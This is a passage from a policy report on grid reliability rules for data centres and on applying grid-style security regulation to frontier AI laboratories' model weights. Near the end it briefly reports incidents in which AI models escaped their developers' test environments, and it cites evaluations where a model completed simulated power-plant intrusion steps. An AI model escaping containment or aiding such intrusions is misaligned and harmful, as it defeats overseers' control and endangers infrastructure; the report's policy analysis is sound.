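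| CLO-002, operations | Supply operating data; follow the grid operator's instructions; keep a working line of communication and train staff to use it | Specify the data they need; keep their own line of communication working |
| CLO-003, protection and monitoring | Record when circuit breakers open and close; coordinate the settings of protective equipment | Record faults and disturbances if they own the main transformer |

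If the data centre owns the main transformer, it has to record the faults and disturbances itself.

These duties would mainly have made the 2024 disturbance less surprising. Planners could have tested what would happen if every power supply in the area reacted to the same fault, and recordings would have shown which sites dropped out and when. But the August drafts would not have required a data centre to stay connected, an ability engineers call *ride-through*. NERC left that to a later standard, and its working group was still preparing the formal request for one in August, a month after the event in Dominion's area.

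A ride-through standard will have to deal with data centres that are already running or have signed connection agreements. Replacing their power supplies could be expensive, and a similar dispute over old equipment delayed the ride-through standard for wind and solar plants. Regional rules may arrive first. PJM filed ride-through provisions for large computational loads in November, citing the July event, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*.

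In early December 2026 NERC's proposal was pending before FERC, and data centres had no enforceable duties under it. Meier advised companies to prepare for implementation beginning in 2027, while IFP, writing before the July order, thought enforceable duties unlikely until at least 2028. Both could be right if registration and some preparation come first. Based on the usual length of FERC reviews and implementation periods, a few duties might apply in late 2027, but 2028 is a safer estimate for most.

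### Security is missing from the first phase

FERC's July order does not mention cyber or physical security. According to Meier's summary, the August drafts contain no requirements for passwords, remote access, software patches or guards. The drafters drew on 12 existing standards, none of them a CIP standard. The large-load working group was also passing its security paper and its request for a security standard to a separate NERC security group. The text NERC filed in November is therefore very unlikely to include security requirements.

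Registration would not automatically bring data centres under the CIP standards. Each standard lists the kinds of registered entity it covers, and none lists computational load owners or operators. A data centre with its own large power plant may also have to register as a generator owner, and the CIP standards would then apply to the plant's control systems.

For now, the main NERC document on data centre security is the voluntary guideline of May 2026. It recommends segmenting networks, controlling remote access, encrypting and authenticating communications, and checking suppliers. It also recommends that data centres and grid companies plan incident response together.

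The lack of binding security rules matters because an attacker could deliberately cause the kind of disruption that faults have so far caused by accident. Software controls a data centre's cooling, backup power and job scheduling. An intruder in the scheduling system could repeatedly stop and restart large computing jobs, making the data centre's power demand fall and rise. If these changes matched one of the grid's natural frequencies, they could build up a large oscillation, much as small, well-timed pushes build up the motion of a swing. Ride-through rules would not prevent this, because the data centre would be following its own software's commands.

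IFP argues that AI has made such an attack more likely. It cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which a model had to complete seven steps to break into a simulated power plant and disrupt its cooling tower. As of March 2026, the best average score was 1.4 steps. In May, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all seven in three of ten attempts. IFP accepts that this does not prove anyone could use the model to break into a well-defended plant. The tests are better evidence of a trend than of what would happen at a real site, where defenders might notice the intrusion.

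### Trading speed for security

Connecting a large data centre to the grid can take years, and developers will pay a good deal to shorten the wait. IFP proposed using this as leverage. Before FERC's decisions in June 2026, it asked FERC to do three things:

- set standard procedures for connecting large loads, with a faster route for those that agree to cut their consumption when the grid is short of power
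- make that faster route conditional on binding security controls for the systems that affect the grid
- direct NERC to write permanent CIP standards for computational loads, covering both cyber and physical security

The conditions would apply while NERC wrote the permanent standards. They would also cover a site while its owner was still designing it, when changes are cheap. They are especially important for the faster route, although IFP does not emphasize this. A site that can cut its consumption on request must have a way to receive and act on the request, and an attacker who took control of it could choose when to switch off the load.

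Under the plan, a developer could avoid the interim controls by waiting in the ordinary queue. Someone would have to inspect the developers who accepted the controls, and grid operators have little experience auditing customers' computers. The plan's legal basis is also weaker than that of NERC's standards. IFP wanted FERC to use section 206 of the Federal Power Act, which lets FERC replace unreasonable terms for transmission service. FERC would have had to explain why terms without security conditions were unreasonable, and opponents could have challenged that explanation in court.

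There are reasonable arguments for leaving security until later. The disturbances NERC has documented came from the way data centres react to ordinary faults, and nobody has shown that an attacker caused one. NERC chose the measures it thought would help most and that it could finish in 2026. It also needs to know who owns and runs these sites before it can enforce anything against them. A security standard would have to specify which of a data centre's systems can affect the grid, and a poorly drafted one could impose heavy costs for equipment that has no effect on it.

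Some first-phase duties would also help against attacks. If planners know how much demand could disappear at once, they can keep enough reserves and equipment to cope, whatever the cause.

The case for waiting weakens as the wait gets longer. If NERC began a security standard in March 2027 and it took as long as the one on internal monitoring, companies would not have to comply until about November 2032. PJM expects data centres to add 30 gigawatts to its peak demand between 2024 and 2030. Many of those data centres would be running before the standard applied, which would give their owners good reason to ask for exemptions.

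On 18 June FERC ordered six regional grid operators to justify or change their rules for large loads, but it did not adopt the bargain. Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) lists the five issues FERC concentrated on, which included clearer application and study processes, protecting other customers from the cost of upgrades, and flexible service, but not security. PJM replied in November with a plan to study connection requests in 12 months, which it said should be twice as fast as its current process.

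FERC could still take up the last part of IFP's proposal by directing NERC to write a security standard in the second phase. That would take time from the same specialists, but it need not delay the first phase. It would also give NERC a deadline, unlike the referral to another working group.

### Power equipment and model weights

NERC has authority over data centres because they affect the bulk power system, and the new standards are limited to those effects. They cover circuit breakers, protective settings, electrical models and communication with grid operators, but not the security of model weights. A thief could copy a frontier model's weights from a registered data centre without noticeably changing the centre's power consumption, and the owner would not have broken any of these rules.

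The rules also apply to sites regardless of what their servers hold. A 50 MW cryptocurrency mine connected at 100 kV would have to register, even though it holds no AI model. A frontier laboratory that rents computing from a cloud company, and neither owns nor operates the site, would not have to register even if its most valuable model was stored there.

A future security standard of the kind IFP wants might indirectly protect model weights. The software that schedules training jobs can affect the grid and may run close to the systems that store the weights, so stronger access controls on the scheduling software could make the weights harder to reach. But an auditor would check whether an intruder could disturb the power supply, so the audit would not cover the storage systems unless they could also affect the grid.

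## Applying the grid model to frontier AI laboratories

Four laws deal directly with security at frontier AI laboratories, but only two, California's and the European Union's, are in force in December 2026. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the main duties under Illinois's law start a year later. The three American laws let each laboratory decide how to protect its model weights.

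### What binds the laboratories now

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" on ten subjects, including how they secure unreleased weights against theft and tampering. Each company chooses its own protections, but the state attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation if it breaks its framework.

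This gives companies a reason to make few and vague promises, since these are hard to break. The first version of CIP-002 similarly let each utility choose its own method for identifying critical assets, and most identified none.

SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, but the theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or bodily injury. A laboratory that discovered a foreign government had copied its best model would generally not have to tell the state until someone was hurt. A utility, by contrast, must report a confirmed compromise of a protected control system within an hour.

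The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) uses the same definition of an incident but shortens the deadline to 72 hours. It also requires an annual independent audit from 2028, which no state had required before, according to the law firm Skadden's summary, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with the law, including its own framework, but does not have to judge whether that framework is strong enough, so a laboratory that accurately described weak security could pass.

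New York's law requires much the same kind of framework as California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the state cut the maximum penalties by 90 per cent before the law took effect, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. But the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* includes a section on rulemaking, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that this power belongs to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Another bill would require the office to set minimum standards for laboratories' frameworks. LegiList's bill-tracking page, *S 10456* (2026), lists the bill as in committee, with its introduction on 15 May as the latest action.

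Article 55 of the EU AI Act goes further, requiring providers of the most capable general-purpose models to ensure an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. Companies that sign the accompanying code of practice, published in July 2025, must state which attackers they intend to resist, including outside criminals and insiders, and adopt the protections it lists or equally effective alternatives. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still satisfy Article 55 in some other way. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to fine companies for violations.

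| Law | In force in December 2026 | Who sets the security controls | Required outside audit | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Yes | The company | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | No, from January 2027 | The company, though a state office can make rules | No | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | No, main duties from January 2028 | The company | Yes, every year | $1 million, then $3 million |
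| EU AI Act | Yes | The law sets a general duty, and the code lists protections | The code calls for outside security reviews | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, outside auditors and board committees. The Associated Press described it as an agreement to self-police, and it has no legal force.

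Earlier that month, OpenAI had called for mandatory national rules, according to Reuters. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reported that the company had already endorsed the approach of the three state laws as the basis for a national standard. Utilities took a similar position in 1999, when competition had made voluntary rules harder to sustain. OpenAI's support for national rules doesn't mean it would accept detailed security requirements, because companies often favour regulation in general but oppose the specific rules that cost them money.

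### Covino's proposal

Christopher Covino, a cyber policy adviser, proposed regulating AI the way the grid is regulated in a 2024 essay for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA). California was then debating SB 1047, an earlier bill whose original version would have created a state division to regulate AI developers. Under Covino's plan, Congress would authorise an industry body to write and enforce standards, and a technically competent government agency would approve them and request new ones, as FERC does for the grid. The body could grow out of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading laboratories, and the safety and security commitments those laboratories had already made.

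Covino wanted the rules to apply to developers because the companies that use AI cannot repair a badly made product. His example was CrowdStrike, a security company whose faulty software update disrupted Delta's flights in 2024. Delta faced investigations and lawsuits, but Covino expected CrowdStrike to escape legal consequences.

Covino also made a political argument, that Republicans and the industry would block a conventional federal regulator but might accept supervised self-regulation. A bill to create a non-governmental body for water utilities' cybersecurity had Republican sponsors and industry support. Covino admitted that technology giants have far more influence over legislators than small water utilities do, and that AI developers would prefer no such body. He expected them to accept one only to avoid something worse.

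He also expected objections about regulatory capture and lax standards, and answered that the law should include strong oversight and a role for civil society. That is sensible, but the essay does not specify who would vote, how audits would work or how large the fines should be. Details like these determined whether a grid utility had to protect anything.

### Other designs, and the case against them

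Mark Thomas, who studied AI governance at Harvard Law School, has worked out more of the details. His main model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American stockbrokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Thomas (2026) argued in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that mandatory membership would stop laboratories from cutting safety to keep up with competitors. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) reports that Google, Google DeepMind's chief executive Demis Hassabis and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent have since backed versions of the idea.

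Thomas proposes that each laboratory appoint safety officers, who would form a committee modelled on NERC's Reliability and Security Technical Committee and warn the new body's board about emerging risks. But he prefers the SEC's powers to FERC's. The SEC can add to and delete from the rules of the bodies it supervises, whereas FERC can only order NERC to propose a standard and, in his account, cannot impose consequences for an inadequate one. This slightly understates FERC's powers, because section 215 also lets it take action against NERC for disobeying an order, though FERC still cannot write the replacement text itself.

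The difference could matter in court because American law limits how far Congress can hand government power to private bodies. Thomas notes that some courts have indicated the supervising agency must be able to edit the private body's rules. A law that copied section 215 might therefore be more open to challenge than one based on the SEC. Congress would have a legal reason, as well as a practical one, to let an AI supervisor edit the rules, which FERC cannot do.

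The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, criticizes the idea of a single self-regulator by pointing to the history of finance. In 1934 Congress left stock exchanges largely to govern themselves, with the SEC able to step in if needed. The exchanges' failures led Congress to expand the SEC's authority in 1975, and more of their decisions came to need federal approval or review. Cato argues that an AI body that could keep a product off the market would face the same pressure for close supervision and would lose the speed that justified creating it.

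The grid provides some evidence that federal control can grow without making the private standards body pointless. FERC issued hundreds of directives to NERC and pressed it to change its voting rules, but the industry's engineers still draft the standards.

The Cato Institute post proposes several specialised private bodies instead, each under an existing agency. A cybersecurity body might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Private experts would set standards and run tests, while the government would either keep the power to impose fines and order a model's withdrawal or have to review such decisions promptly. A separate security body is attractive for protecting model weights because security is a narrower subject than AI safety and the responsible agency already knows something about it. Such a body would also be less likely to accept weaker security in exchange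 for stronger rules on something else.

Other opponents object to mandatory audits. In CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*, a representative of TechNet, a technology industry association, warned that Illinois would require private actors to make "highly subjective determinations". The state's Senate Republican leader said he saw nothing to stop his next-door neighbour from acting as an auditor. Legislators later added rules on who could conduct the audits. TechNet's complaint about subjectivity still has some merit, but it also partly supports common standards. An auditor has more room for opinion when judging a company's vague framework than when checking whether administrators use multi-factor authentication.

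### Which systems to cover

The state laws use revenue and training computation to define which companies and models they cover. A standard for weight security would also need to identify systems, as CIP-002 does. It would have to cover any system that holds the weights or can give access to them, including backups, the servers that process customers' requests, and administrators' accounts.

The grid's general lesson also applies to AI laboratories. If each laboratory chose its own method, some would list too few systems, so the standard should set fixed criteria and assume that a system is covered until the company shows otherwise. The standard would need different thresholds, however, because megawatts and kilovolts measure what a power system can lose, and one small storage server may hold a whole model.

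Laboratories could also find a loophole similar to the 1,500-megawatt one. Large models often run across several processors, each holding part of the weights. If a standard covered only systems that held a complete copy, a company might argue that eight servers holding an eighth each were exempt. The standard would have to treat the servers as one system whenever one intruder could collect all the parts.

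A list of the machines that hold a laboratory's model weights would be harder to keep accurate than a list of substations, which don't move, because an engineer can copy a file to a new machine in minutes. But unlike a utility, which can't protect its customers by owning fewer substations, a laboratory can make its weights safer and its list shorter by keeping fewer copies.

### Shared harm

Utilities have a direct reason to care about each other's security, since a neighbour's failure can black out their own customers. AI laboratories' systems are not physically connected in this way. If thieves copy one company's model, its rivals' systems keep working, and a rival may even gain from the loss.

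Someone who steals a model can try to remove its safeguards and use it for cyberattacks on people who never dealt with the developer. Because a laboratory's own losses are only part of the damage, the case for binding rules on the grid also applies to AI. The case for leaving enforcement to other laboratories is weaker. Macey and colleagues treat having a reason to police one another as a condition for self-regulation, and laboratories have less reason to do so than the old utilities did.

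Thomas replies that companies want their rivals inspected, because each rule costs some companies more than others. That could produce many complaints, though mostly about rules that hurt a rival. The nuclear industry is a better example for his reply, since it created a self-regulatory body after the accident at Three Mile Island. Nuclear companies run their plants separately, but an accident at one could turn the public against all of them. A disastrous theft might have a similar effect on AI companies, although they could also try to show that the victim was unusually careless.

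Opponents of mandates can also argue that a stolen model soon loses its value. IFP, whose proposal covers data centres' effects on the grid, not model weights, writes that freely downloadable and Chinese models are on average only months behind the frontier. If a thief could legally download a similar model six months later, expensive protection would delay access only briefly. That delay could still help if software companies use it to repair the flaws that the new model can find. The argument is weaker for a laboratory that keeps its most dangerous model private for longer, and it fails if other developers stop publishing their weights.

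### Who would write the rules

The grid has roughly 1,500 registered entities, while Thomas expects an AI regulator to have perhaps a dozen members. NERC's weighted ballot would make little sense for so few companies. If twelve laboratories had one vote each and a standard needed two-thirds, any five could block it. Thomas also warns that companies that own stakes in one another might vote together.

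NERC's vote is open to the public, but *The Key to Electric Grid Reliability* (2025) still describes the organization as dominated by large, established companies and short of public input. The paper recommends stronger oversight by FERC. In AI, the large companies would make up almost the entire membership of a similar body.

Thomas would give independent members a majority of two or three seats on the board. Full-time technical staff would draft the rules with help from engineers on loan from laboratories. This drafting arrangement seems better suited to AI than NERC's volunteer teams.

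Another reason to give laboratories less control over the text is that much of the relevant expertise lies elsewhere. Power companies earned their role partly because they knew how old control equipment behaved. Laboratories know how researchers use weights and which restrictions would stop their work, but intelligence agencies, cloud providers and security companies know a good deal that laboratories don't about keeping out foreign spies. The grid precedent supports involving the regulated companies in the drafting, but a weight-security standard would need more outside authors.

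Laboratories could fairly object that outsiders might write rules that stop them from training models at all. Companies should therefore have a duty to explain such problems early and in public, or in confidence where security requires it, but they should not have a veto. FERC asked NERC for much the same thing in 2010.

An industry of a dozen laboratories is also easier to supervise. A regulator could visit each one several times a year, instead of auditing it every three years or less often, and could rely less on self-reports. Small companies would find it harder to escape notice, but each large one would have more influence over the regulator than any single utility has over NERC.

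### Auditors and secrecy

A utility cannot choose its auditor. Its regional entity assigns the audit staff and decides how often they come. Under the Illinois law, by contrast, the laboratory hires and pays its auditor. The law forbids either party to have a financial interest in the other and bars payment that depends on the result, but an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient.

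The grid's method should transfer, and a small industry could afford it. Thomas suggests that employing a high-quality AI engineer costs about $1 million a year. At that rate, ten engineers for each of twelve laboratories would cost about $120 million a year in pay. That is a lot for a regulator but would add little to the industry's costs. Finding 120 people who understand both security and large AI systems would be harder than paying them, and some would come from the companies they had to inspect.

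The Cato Institute post argues for several competing evaluators, who could check each other's work and develop better tests. Competition would help if the government assigned evaluators to laboratories and compared their results. If laboratories chose their own, the most lenient evaluator might get the most work, as the post acknowledges.

Secrecy is a harder problem, because an AI regulator that gathered evidence in one protected system, as NERC does, would hold every laboratory's security plans in one place, and that system would be an obvious target. Legislation from the Illinois General Assembly handles this better. It requires a laboratory to show the auditor unredacted documents, but lets the laboratory insist on review at its own offices and forbid the auditor to copy or remove them.

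The same law allows too much redaction in what the public sees and may leave the state with too little information. The company publishes a redacted audit report, from which it may remove whatever is necessary to protect its cybersecurity or trade secrets, and normally sends the state the same version. A state official could learn that the company had fallen short without learning how thieves might exploit the weakness. On the grid, auditors and FERC can see details withheld from the public, and an AI regulator would need the same access.

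Anonymous enforcement notices would not work for frontier AI laboratories, because with a dozen laboratories, readers could often guess which one an "unidentified developer" was. It would be simpler to name the company and disclose the fine once the flaw was repaired, and keep the technical details confidential.

### Paying for protection

Many utilities can recover the cost of required security through the prices their regulators approve. A laboratory has no guaranteed customers and must persuade investors to pay for security that earns nothing directly. A laboratory that spends heavily on security when its competitors don't may release its models later or charge more for them.

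AI laboratories therefore cannot recover security costs through regulated rates, but binding rules can work without this. Independent power producers sell electricity at market prices and still have to follow the CIP standards. A common rule also removes much of the competitive disadvantage of spending on security, because every laboratory it covers has to do so. Foreign developers and smaller companies outside the rule would still have an advantage, which may explain why Thomas wants foreign models to meet the same requirements before American cloud companies can offer them.

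Some owners of blackstart generators appear to have withdrawn them partly because of the cost of complying with CIP. A laboratory might similarly avoid AI security rules by moving training to a country with weaker ones, or by keeping a model just below the threshold. The rules would have to apply to the weights wherever the company stored them.

Thomas proposes a levy on computing providers, who would pass the cost on to their customers. The levy would fund the regulator and make it less dependent on any one laboratory, but it would not cover a laboratory's guards, engineers or new equipment, which are likely to cost far more. If the public wants more protection than any laboratory could profitably buy, the government may have to pay for some of it.

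### How quickly rules could change

The grid's CIP standards took between 19 and about 80 months to go from an order or review to their first deadline, which would be far too slow for AI. IFP writes that AI models' ability to carry out cyberattacks is doubling about every five months. The standard on internal monitoring took 68 months, long enough for more than 13 doublings at that rate. The trend is unlikely to continue unchanged for that long, but attackers would still have much better tools at the end than at the start.

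A regulator of AI laboratories should be able to move faster, since much of the delay on the grid comes from fitting new equipment into old control systems. A dozen laboratories replace their computers more often than utilities replace control systems, and they already employ many of the engineers they would need. Some changes, such as new secure hardware, would still take years.

Finance has a better procedure for small changes. Thomas explains that a minor FINRA rule can take effect when it is published, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse it. Larger changes go through public comment first and often take a few months. The main objectives of an AI standard could go through the slower process, with the technical tests kept in an annex that staff could update quickly. Someone would have to stop the standards body from classifying important changes as minor.

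Setting standards quickly gives companies less time to plan and may force them to replace a system they have just bought. But NERC moved its first standards for data centres from an accepted project to a filing in about eight months, so even the grid's process can go faster when it has a firm deadline and a limited task. Thomas would also let the supervisor write its own rule if the industry missed the deadline, a threat that FERC cannot make.

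### What a grid fine would mean to a laboratory

The $10 million grid settlement of 2019, reportedly with Duke Energy, would be a tiny sum for a leading laboratory. In August 2026, Reuters reported, citing a source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. An annualised figure projects revenue from a recent period over a full year. It is unaudited, and companies can calculate it in different ways, so the comparison is approximate.

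| Penalty | Amount | Share of $65 billion | Time to earn it at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid settlement of 2019 | $10 million | 0.015 per cent | 81 minutes |
| Grid maximum, one violation for one day | $1.58 million | 0.002 per cent | 13 minutes |
| Grid maximum, one violation for a year | $578 million | 0.89 per cent | 3.2 days |
| California maximum per violation | $1 million | 0.0015 per cent | 8 minutes |
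| New York or Illinois maximum for a repeated violation | $3 million | 0.005 per cent | 24 minutes |
| EU maximum, applied to the run rate | $1.95 billion | 3 per cent | 11 days |

The $10 million fine was about 0.04 per cent of Duke's revenue in 2018. The same share of $65 billion would be about $27 million, and the same share of OpenAI's reported run rate of nearly $70 billion would be about $29 million. Scaling the fine to revenue would therefore make it larger but hardly a stronger deterrent.

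The EU figure in the table is probably too high for a company growing this fast, because the law bases the ceiling on turnover in the previous financial year. If that turnover had been $20 billion, the ceiling would be $600 million. The alternative figure of €15 million sets the ceiling only for companies with turnover below €500 million, since 3 per cent of any larger turnover is more than €15 million.

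The legal ceiling on grid penalties is higher than the record of fines suggests. It applies to each violation for each day, so penalties could exceed $1.95 billion after about 1,230 violation-days, such as ten violations that each lasted a little over four months. NERC has never used anything close to that power in a CIP case. A daily ceiling would be a useful addition to the state AI laws, but a regulator would also have to be willing to use it.

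Suppose, using invented numbers, that a laboratory saves $100 million by leaving out a protection, and an auditor has a one in four chance of detecting it. A company that cared only about money would ignore any fine below $400 million. The state maximums would not deter it unless the attorney general could prove hundreds of violations, but the EU's probably would.

Regulators could also suspend sales of a model, as Thomas suggests. A similar penalty is rarely practical on the grid, because switching off a utility would punish its customers. At a run rate of $65 billion, a week without sales would cost the company $1.25 billion. Suspending sales would not by itself protect the weights, which would still be on the company's servers. If poor security was the problem, it would make more sense to order the company to remove the weights from the unsafe systems until it had repaired those systems.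 Either order would hurt customers who depended on the model, though usually less than losing electricity would.

### How strong an attacker to plan for

The best-known scale for weight security comes from RAND, an American research organisation. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo and colleagues defined five security levels by the attackers each should probably defeat. The resources they describe for those attackers are rough upper limits for a single operation.

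| Level | Attackers | People and time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days | $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks | $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months | $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state institutions in a standard operation | 100 people, a year | $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states, with the theft as a top priority | 1,000 people, several years | $1 billion |

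RAND did not rate the CIP standards on this scale. The standards' rules for medium- and high-impact systems would stop many attackers at levels 1 and 2, and some at level 3. Laboratories that already patch promptly, use multi-factor authentication and monitor their networks would gain little from a rule requiring these measures, but it would stop them from dropping one to save money or meet a release date.

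A CIP-style minimum would not reach levels 4 and 5. The attackers those levels address can use flaws nobody else knows about, recruit employees, tamper with equipment before delivery or enter buildings. CIP-004 requires a criminal record check at least every seven years, which would not identify an engineer whom a foreign government recruited last month. It was also written for human staff. The Cato Institute post mentions recent incidents in which AI models escaped their developers' test environments, so a laboratory may also have to protect its weights from software it runs itself.

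The limit comes mainly from what the CIP standards require, not from their being compulsory. A regulator could demand stronger measures, such as storing weights in very few places or using hardware that keeps them encrypted while a model runs. But RAND's 2024 study concluded that protection against the most capable attackers would take years of further investment and probably help from national security agencies. If a regulator required that protection before the technology existed, it could end up fining every laboratory, or laboratories could produce paperwork that made an impossible standard look achievable.

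Some strong protections are easy to check. For example, RAND recommends limiting how much data can leave the network that holds a model's weights, and an auditor could measure this limit directly. A model with one trillion parameters stored in two bytes each occupies two terabytes. A thief could send out that file in about 2.3 days at 10 megabytes a second, but would need more than 230 days at 100 kilobytes a second, which gives the company much longer to notice. However, a laboratory might have difficulty serving millions of customers through such a narrow connection, and the limit would not stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building.

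### Testing defences by attacking them

Adversarial exercises could partly correct for the grid regime's reliance on records. A regulator could hire experts to try to steal a harmless file that the laboratory had protected in the same way as real weights. If the experts got the file, the laboratory would fail, even with immaculate patch records. Nuclear power provides a precedent, since the 2005 energy law that gave FERC authority over grid reliability also requires mock attacks on nuclear plants at least once every three years.

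These exercises are better at revealing weak security than at confirming strong security. If an attacker has a 20 per cent chance of success on each independent attempt, a laboratory has a 51 per cent chance of withstanding three attempts. To be 95 per cent confident that the chance of success per attempt was below 10 per cent, a regulator would need to see 29 failed attempts in a row. Repeated attacks by the same team would not be fully independent, so even 29 might be too few.

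The testers also have to be as capable as the attackers they represent. Ten experts with several months and $1 million could give a reasonable test of level 3. No regulator is likely to spend $1 billion on a practice attack, and lawful testers cannot threaten an employee's family. Passing a test would therefore not prove that a laboratory had reached level 5.

Regulators can avoid part of this problem by starting the exercise inside the network. They could give testers an ordinary engineer's account and see whether the laboratory detected them before they reached the file. This would test the inner defences against an intruder who had already used an unknown flaw or recruited an employee. AI tools could make such exercises cheaper to repeat, provided the testers kept them under control.

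Procedural evidence would still be useful, because an exercise covers only the routes the testers try, while an inventory can reveal a forgotten copy of the weights that nobody thought to attack. Regulators could drop records that only show staff followed a routine, and keep lists of copies, access rights and unresolved flaws. They should also penalise a laboratory for hiding or failing to repair a weakness, not simply for losing the exercise. Otherwise, laboratories would have a strong reason to ask for easy tests.
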